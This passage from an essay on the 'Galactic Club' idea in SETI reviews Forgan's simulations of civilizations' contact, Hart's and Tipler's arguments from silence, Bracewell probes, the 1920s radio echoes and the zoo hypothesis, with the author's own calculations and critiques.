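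Hair cited Bracewell's *Preemption of the Galaxy by the first advanced civilization* (1982). Bracewell's argument, as in his 1979 essay, was about settlement by the first species able to travel. Later authors proposed an early civilization that enforces rules on independent latecomers. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) credits Bracewell with the second, which it calls the "pre-emptive civilization".

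The astronomer Duncan Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replied that Hair had considered time but not distance. He was testing the zoo hypothesis, the idea that other civilizations know of us and deliberately avoid contact, which requires them all to keep the same policy. For each civilization and the next to emerge, he calculated

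H = c²t² − d²

where t is the time between their emergence, d the distance between them and c the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilization can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, and the younger one grows up under its influence. If H is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first.

Forgan placed civilizations at random around a flat ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy. A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years, and the Sun is roughly 8 kiloparsecs from the centre. In 10,000 runs at each of five settings, H kept switching between positive and negative, breaking what he called the "chain of culture". In 30 runs of a more detailed model, which included the formation of stars and planets, civilizations were rare and the chain broke at least once in every run.

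His values for H seem to contain an error of scale. He treats an H of 2,000 square kiloparsecs as a head start of about 50 million years, but its square root is 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in under 150,000 years. Applying the formula directly to his simple model gives a milder result. With 10,000 civilizations emerging over a few billion years, the chain still breaks about 600 times, but with 100 civilizations it usually holds.

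That does not rescue Hair's proposal, because H does not include how long civilizations last. If only a hundred emerge over such a period, they typically appear tens of millions of years apart, and each would have to survive that long to pass anything on to the next. Forgan acknowledged that one very durable early civilization could pass things on to all the later ones, but he thought this improbable.

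### Forgan's Club and cliques

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, added civilizations' lifetimes and counted the resulting groups. He used a wider ring, from 6 to 10 kiloparsecs, and ran the model 30 times for each setting. The first civilization to emerge leads the first group. A later civilization joins that group if it emerges after the leader's signal could have reached it and both survive long enough to communicate. The earliest civilization left over leads a second group, and so on until every civilization belongs to a group.

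Suppose that one civilization emerges in year 0 and another emerges 20,000 light years away in year 30,000. The first one's signal could arrive in year 20,000, so the newcomer finds it waiting and joins the group:

30,000² − 20,000² = 500 million, which is positive

If the newcomer emerges in year 15,000 instead, the signal is still 5,000 years away:

15,000² − 20,000² = −175 million, which is negative

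The newcomer then starts a group of its own or joins a different leader's.

For most settings, Forgan found several groups, which he called "Galactic Cliques". When civilizations lasted 100,000 years and their emergence times had a standard deviation of one million years, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than a thousand civilizations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilizations. A single Club therefore needs many civilizations to emerge at nearly the same time. Forgan considered this unlikely, because even a gamma-ray burst that reset evolution on many planets would affect only part of the ring.

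He gives three figures for how long civilizations must last for a single Club to form. The figure is about 250,000 years in the results, for 500 civilizations, much longer than one million years in the conclusions, and an average of "several millions of years" in the abstract. The abstract's figure fits his procedure best. With a standard deviation of one million years, the first and last of 500 civilizations would emerge about six million years apart, so a leader that could influence others only while it was alive would need to last nearly that long to reach them all.

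Forgan also concluded that one ancient, long-lived civilization would not be enough to unite the Galaxy. His test combined a short average lifetime with wide variation, so the long-lived civilization need not have been the first. By his rule, a signal crosses the ring in about 65,000 years, so a first civilization with a longer head start could reach every newcomer for as long as it survived. Hair's proposal would then work, but only if the first civilization were among the very few that last.

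Kipping and Lewis cite Forgan's work when they call a single culture across the Galaxy "highly contrived". His simulation supports that view for a culture that newcomers inherit. Bracewell's Club requires less, because it recruits civilizations after they have emerged. In the second example above, the signal arrives when the newcomer is 5,000 years old. Forgan counts this as a failure, but if both civilizations last 100,000 years, they still have time for two full exchanges.

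Forgan's grouping rule also compares each civilization only with a leader. A newcomer that had heard from an ordinary member but not from the leader would count as outside the group, even though contact with any one member is enough to join a chain of communication. Forgan allows that groups may later merge, since they overlap in space and the motion of the stars mixes them further. He expects groups that meet to hold different views about rights and responsibilities, which would make it hard to agree on a common policy, but they could still exchange knowledge.

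### Contact after emergence

Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020) ran a simulation closer to Bracewell's Club in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*. They counted a contact whenever one civilization's signals reached another during its lifetime, whether or not it had developed its own customs. They ran the simulation more than 150,000 times, varying how often civilizations emerge, how long they last and how far their signals carry. Every civilization transmitted in all directions and listened perfectly, so the results are upper limits.

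Contact was extremely unlikely unless the Galaxy held many civilizations with long lifetimes, and lifetime mattered more than number. When a new civilization emerged every thousand years, those lasting 50,000 years each made up to about 100 contacts, while shorter-lived ones made around ten at most. In the most crowded setting, with a new civilization every century, one civilization could make more than 300 contacts. Bracewell's formula has two emerging every year, 200 times the rate in that setting, so these poor odds apply to his Club mainly if he overestimated how often civilizations emerge.

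Many of these contacts are one-way. Lares and colleagues give the example of two civilizations 100 light years apart that emerge 80 years apart and last 50 years each. The second hears the first for 30 years, but by then the first is gone, so it never learns of the second. Such contacts would be very common in Bracewell's pessimistic case. If signals carried far enough, those from about a thousand civilizations would be passing the Earth at any time, but hardly any of the senders would survive long enough to receive an answer.

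Lares and colleagues left out probes and other physical messengers, but they noted that a transmitter that outlives its makers could help link civilizations far apart in time. A Bracewell probe could do this for a newcomer whose nearest neighbour had died out, if it carried a record of another member that was still alive.

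## What the lack of contact implies

Nobody has found an alien probe in the Solar System or recognized a message from one. The argument from this silence against a Galactic Club has four premises:

1. An old network of civilizations would have a probe here by now.
2. The probe would announce itself when it heard our radio signals.
3. We would notice the announcement.
4. We have noticed nothing.

The conclusion drawn from the lack of contact is that no such network exists. Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, objected that the steps in such arguments are only probable. Even if aliens would probably be here if they existed, and we would probably see them if they were here, it does not follow from our seeing nothing that they don't exist.

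He is right that this is not a proof, but silence can still be evidence. Let a be the probability that a Club would have a probe here, b the probability that such a probe would announce itself, and c the probability that we would notice. The silence then multiplies the odds that a Club exists by

1 − a × b × c

If a, b and c are all 0.9, the odds fall to about 27 per cent of what they were. If any one of them is close to zero, the odds hardly change. Freitas added that nobody has statistics on aliens from which to set the starting odds, but the multiplier doesn't depend on those odds, so the dispute is about the values of a, b and c.

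### Settlers and copying probes

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the fact that no beings from space live on Earth now, which he called "Fact A." He then examined why they might have stayed away.

Energy did not seem to be an obstacle to interstellar travel. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases 0.007 Fc², so if the engine turns a third of that into motion, F must be 2.14 M to reach that speed. The ship also has to carry the fuel for stopping, so it starts out with about nine times its own mass in fuel, which Hart thought modest.

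Time did not seem to explain the lack of contact either. Settlers who moved out at that speed, with each colony founding others, would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, so the chance that we appeared within two million years of the first travellers would be about one in 5,000.

The remaining explanations concerned motives. Hart granted that the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega might have preferred contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC. But they could have changed their minds by 599,000 BC, and the inhabitants of Sirius might never have shared that preference. A lack of interest explains Fact A only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history.

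Fact A is about settlers, and members of the Club need not settle anywhere. Hart allowed that a few civilizations might never choose to travel. His argument is a problem for the Club because, among many old members, at least one should have begun settling and reached the Earth before we evolved. Ben Zuckerman gave a motive for settling in a chapter of Zuckerman and Hart (1995), *Extraterrestrials*. He argued that the star of any civilization that lasts long enough will swell into a red giant and then fade, so its inhabitants will have to adapt or leave.

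*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) estimates how reliably the Club's members would have to avoid expanding. It calls civilizations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they lack at least one of these traits. Bracewell's Club would consist of quiet civilizations. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever been active in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud.

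Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, applied the argument to probes instead of settlers. He adopted Bracewell's case for probes and added that one could make itself impossible to overlook, if necessary by building a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles across and putting it in orbit. The main objection to Bracewell's scheme was its cost, which self-replication answered because the makers would pay only for the first few probes.

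Tipler argued that any species able to signal between stars would soon be able to send probes that copy themselves. Humans had rockets about 600 years before they suspected that radio waves existed. They still lacked a machine with human-level intelligence that could build anything, including itself, from asteroids, but computer experts expected one within a century. Probes launched by chemical rockets could swing past Jupiter and the Sun and leave the Solar System at 0.0003 of the speed of light, and their copies would explore the Galaxy in about 300 million years. Probes that travelled at a twentieth of the speed of light and took 100 years to copy themselves would need four million years. Tipler estimated that launching three slow probes would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

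In his view, collapse could explain the silence only if civilizations died within about a century of learning to use radio, before launching any probes, because probes would carry on after their makers had died. On optimistic assumptions about how often civilizations arise, about ten would then exist at any time, too far apart and too short-lived to talk to each other or form a Club.

Carl Sagan and William Newman called this approach "solipsistic" in a 1983 reply. As Centauri Dreams explains, they thought it violated the Copernican principle, the assumption that we occupy no special place in the universe. But Tipler relied on a version of the same principle when he assumed that other species would spread as life on Earth does. We also cannot infer from the principle how often intelligence evolves. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had warned in 1972 that scientists might have gone too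 far in rejecting the belief that the Earth is special.

Newman and Sagan objected more specifically to the timetable. In their model, which Drake (1985) summarizes, settlement spreads through the Galaxy much like a diffusing gas. They supposed that very advanced cultures keep their populations constant and feel little pressure to expand. According to *Xenology*, this slows the spread enough to make it barely possible that the nearest expanding civilization has not yet reached Earth. The argument is a fair reply to Hart but a weaker one to Tipler, because his probes would multiply regardless of their makers' birth rate.

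The lack of contact counts against the Club that Bracewell hoped for even if its probes cannot copy themselves. In his optimistic case, the nearest member is 100 light years away and lasts five million years. If it launched one probe a year at a hundredth of the speed of light, its probes would reach all thousand of its likely stars within 11,000 years, so one should be here. Copying matters more for a sparse Club of long-lived members. A member whose nearest neighbour was 2,000 light years away would have to search about ten million likely stars, and the first round would take ten million years at one launch a year.

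### Bracewell on being first

In *Preemption of the Galaxy by the first advanced civilization*, Bracewell considered the possibility that we are alone. The essay appeared in 1982 in the proceedings of a symposium on the absence of extraterrestrials, and Zuckerman and Hart reprinted it in 1995.

Bracewell began by criticizing the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying a series of factors. He remarked that nobody would count the fish in the sea by multiplying the rate at which fish form by their average lifetime, because there are too many kinds of fish. The same objection applies to his own 1960 formula, which also multiplies a birth rate by a lifetime.

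Bracewell treated the number of civilizations as an open question and asked what we should do in each case. If civilizations are common, we should listen for radio signals. If they are rarer, we should watch for a probe, and he now thought we should do more of the work of making contact. A probe would not have to stop here if we were watching for one flying past. At several tens of kilometres per second, it would spend many days in the inner Solar System, long enough to transmit its message, and it would be cheaper to send without a heavy braking rocket.

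A probe that only flies past also weakens the argument from silence, because it could have come and gone at any time before we had radio. However, its journey would take much longer. At 30 kilometres per second, it would need a million years to cover 100 light years.

In the third case, which comes from his 1960 paper, civilizations die out too soon to exchange signals. In the last, we are alone, and Bracewell thought this deserved equal attention. He argued for it from the history of the Earth. Intelligence could have evolved in many places, but tree kangaroos never came down to hunt in groups on the Australian savannah, and raccoons never took up hunting buffalo on the prairies. Intelligence evolved in Africa, and humans walked to the other continents in less time than it would have taken to evolve there independently. Their presence now prevents any rival from developing. Bracewell expected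 the same to happen on Mars, where humans would arrive before any Martians could evolve.

For the Galaxy, Bracewell relied on the idea that migrants could reach the centre in far less time than intelligence took to evolve on Earth. He had first published this idea in the *San Francisco Examiner* in 1975 and also used it in *Man's Role in the Galaxy*.

This threatens the Club in a way that silence alone does not, because if the first species to travel fills the Galaxy, there may never be a second. But Bracewell's comparison leaves out how many planets life is evolving on at once. Pre-emption depends on the time between the first civilization and the second anywhere in the Galaxy. By his 1960 estimate, two arise every year, so millions would appear while the first was still on its way to the centre. The first could fill the Galaxy before a second appeared only if civilizations were rare enough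 to arise millions of years apart.

The abstract mentions the lack of contact and says that perhaps humans are the first, but the essay is more cautious. In it, Bracewell declined to make up his mind without evidence. He wrote that if we are alone, "we may be on the threshold of a magnificent destiny," but he said only that we could fill the Galaxy, not that we would.

### Echoes from the 1920s

A probe may also have contacted us already without anyone understanding it. In the late 1920s the Norwegian geophysicist Carl Størmer and his Dutch collaborator Balthasar van der Pol studied unexplained echoes of short-wave radio signals. Time's *Message from a Star* gives delays of up to 15 seconds. An echo delayed by 15 seconds either came from 2.25 million kilometres away, nearly six times as far as the Moon, or from something that held the signal before returning it. Lunan (2022) adds that the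 delays began at three seconds and varied in complicated sequences, while the strength of the echoes stayed the same.

Bracewell mentioned the echoes in 1960 because his probe would open contact by repeating our signals. In 1973 Duncan Lunan, a Scottish science writer, claimed to have decoded them. He plotted the length of each delay against its place in the sequence and saw a map of the constellation Boötes. He concluded that the probe came from the double star Epsilon Boötis. The bright star Arcturus appeared where it had been 13,000 years ago, not where it is now, and Lunan took that as the date of the probe's arrival.

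Lunan withdrew his whole translation in 1976, after two problems emerged. Astronomers' reference books had understated the distance to Epsilon Boötis. At the true distance, 203 light years, its larger star must once have been as hot as Sirius, too bright and short-lived for life to have evolved on its planets. Better records of the echoes also ruled out most of his other star maps.

Lunan's method would have been weak even with a more suitable star. According to Time, his first plot showed no pattern, and he found the constellation only after swapping the axes. He also treated misplaced stars as part of the message, so a poor fit could not count against his interpretation. He now thinks he may have withdrawn too much, but his new argument rests on star alignments at Stonehenge. The ground marking that suggested these alignments partly coincides with heavy machinery tracks.

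The echoes themselves are harder to dismiss. In their 1971 report *LDEs, Hoaxes, and the Cosmic Repeater Hypothesis*, Villard, Fraser-Smith and Cassam judged an extraterrestrial origin as plausible as any other for the very long delays. Three years later, Anthony Lawton and S. J. Newton proposed a natural cause: clouds of charged gas that might form near L4 and L5, the two points on the Moon's orbit equally distant from the Earth and the Moon. Boyce, writing for the SETI League, notes that others have often cited this explanation to dismiss further investigation. Lunan objects that such clouds would scatter because their particles repel one another.

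The echoes are poor evidence of a probe, even though their cause is not agreed. The probe Bracewell described would have gone on to test the operators' equipment and then send a message, and nobody has reported either. Bracewell suspected an undiscovered effect in the atmosphere and later gave up the idea that a probe caused the echoes.

### How much anyone has searched

L4 and L5 are also good places to park a probe, because an object can stay there with little fuel. Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes searched both points with telescopes and reported in 1980 and 1983 that they had found nothing. The first search could have detected an object the size of the Skylab space station, and the second could have detected one the size of the Pioneer 10 spacecraft. Both could have missed a probe the size of a human head, the size Bracewell imagined in 2000.

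Freitas estimated in 1985 how much of the Solar System remained to be searched for objects between one and ten metres across. Existing surveys could have detected one only within 0.01 to 1 astronomical units of the Earth, depending on its size and brightness. At least 99.999 per cent of the space out to Pluto's orbit was therefore unexplored. Photographs detailed enough to show such an object covered less than a tenth of the Earth's surface, about 1 per cent of the Moon's and 0.1 per cent of Mars's. Spacecraft have since mapped the Moon and Mars in much more detail, but they would still miss buried objects.

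These figures apply to probes that are dead, dormant or hiding. An active Bracewell probe would answer on a frequency we were already using, so we could notice it without a telescope. Such a probe is designed to alert us, which makes it an exception to Freitas's point, reasonable for alien objects in general, that it is unwarranted to assume they would do so. The probe may have failed before we had radio, but a Club that wanted to keep watch on the Sun would then have had to replace it.

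Recent searches are for silent probes. Centauri Dreams describes a project to examine images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter with AI models that have already identified debris from human missions. The site describes the Moon as an obvious place to look, but not the only one.

Others are studying star-like flashes on photographic plates from old sky surveys, made before artificial satellites could reflect sunlight. According to exoreality's *Lurkers in the Dark*, the astronomers Nigel Hambly and Andrew Blair found that the images were narrower and rounder than those of nearby stars, which suggests flaws in the emulsion. Beatriz Villarroel, Enrique Solano and Geoffrey Marcy replied in 2025 that a flash lasting less than a second would also look sharper, because the atmosphere and the telescope's movement blur a star's image over many minutes. Their reply answers the objection but does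 not show that the flashes came from alien objects, since a flaw and a brief flash could look alike.

### A Club that keeps quiet

A working probe could be in the solar system without instructions to contact us. Bracewell supposed in 1960 that the first probes might only listen and report home. If one heard our broadcasts in the 1920s, its report would reach a world 100 light years away in the 2020s, and new instructions would arrive in the 2120s. Its silence today would therefore be weak evidence about the Club's intentions.

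According to the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, other civilizations are deliberately silent and have set the Earth aside as a kind of wildlife preserve. *Xenology* lists several variants, including a quarantine until we are socially mature and a general rule against interference.

David Schwartzman considered three explanations for the lack of contact, according to Centauri Dreams. He rejected the first, that we are alone, because he thinks large brains are a fairly common outcome on Earth-like planets. He also rejected the second, that nobody knows about us, because a civilization with a head start of billions of years could have placed Bracewell probes throughout the Galaxy. The remaining explanation is that the Galactic Club considers us too primitive. Schwartzman thinks we could qualify by ending war and poverty and preserving much of the Earth's biodiversity.

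Readers of the site objected that he was projecting his own hopes for humanity onto beings about whom we know nothing. His process of elimination also depends on other civilizations having a head start of billions of years. If civilizations last five million years on average, a survivor that old would be very unusual.

Schwartzman's Club is nearly the reverse of Bracewell's, which spends its resources on finding newcomers, because its members have already found one and refuse to contact it. This change protects the Club from the argument from silence, but only by setting b close to zero, and we could not distinguish a Club that hides well from no Club at all.

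Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch asked in *Nature Astronomy* whether the zoo hypothesis is the only remaining alternative to there being no other civilizations. They find the other explanations for the silence even less plausible, but they are not confident in this one. According to Centauri Dreams, their main difficulty is that many civilizations with separate origins would have to agree on the same rules about contact, and perhaps keep them for billions of years. The first civilization to arise might impose the rules, but Forgan's simulations suggest that its influence would seldom reach all the others.

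Hiding would also be hard in practice. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch point out that advanced technology gives off waste heat, and that spacefaring civilizations would leave debris, some of which should drift into the Solar System. We can look for both. Tipler had argued that visitors who came when the Earth had only single-celled life would have had no reason to conceal their work, and that the asteroid belt should be full of their rubbish. He admitted that this was not conclusive, since a civilization with sufficiently advanced technology could hide if it wanted to.

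One dissenting member could break the silence. Suppose a hundred civilizations can reach the Sun, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of contacting us against the rules. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Members of a Club would not decide independently, because they talk to each other and could punish a rule-breaker by withholding knowledge. But punishment would come too late to stop the message, since nothing can overtake a radio signal.

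The objection is strongest against a zoo that has lasted for most of the Earth's history, because it requires that no member settled here in all that time. It is weaker if the Club is interested only in technological societies, as the astronomer Amri Wandel suggests, since the silence then has to last only a few hundred or a few thousand years. In Bracewell's optimistic case, no home world has yet had time to hear our broadcasts and reply. Only a probe already here, or a message sent before anyone knew we had radio, could have broken the silence. If the Club leaves each star to its nearest member, perhaps only one civilization has a probe here.
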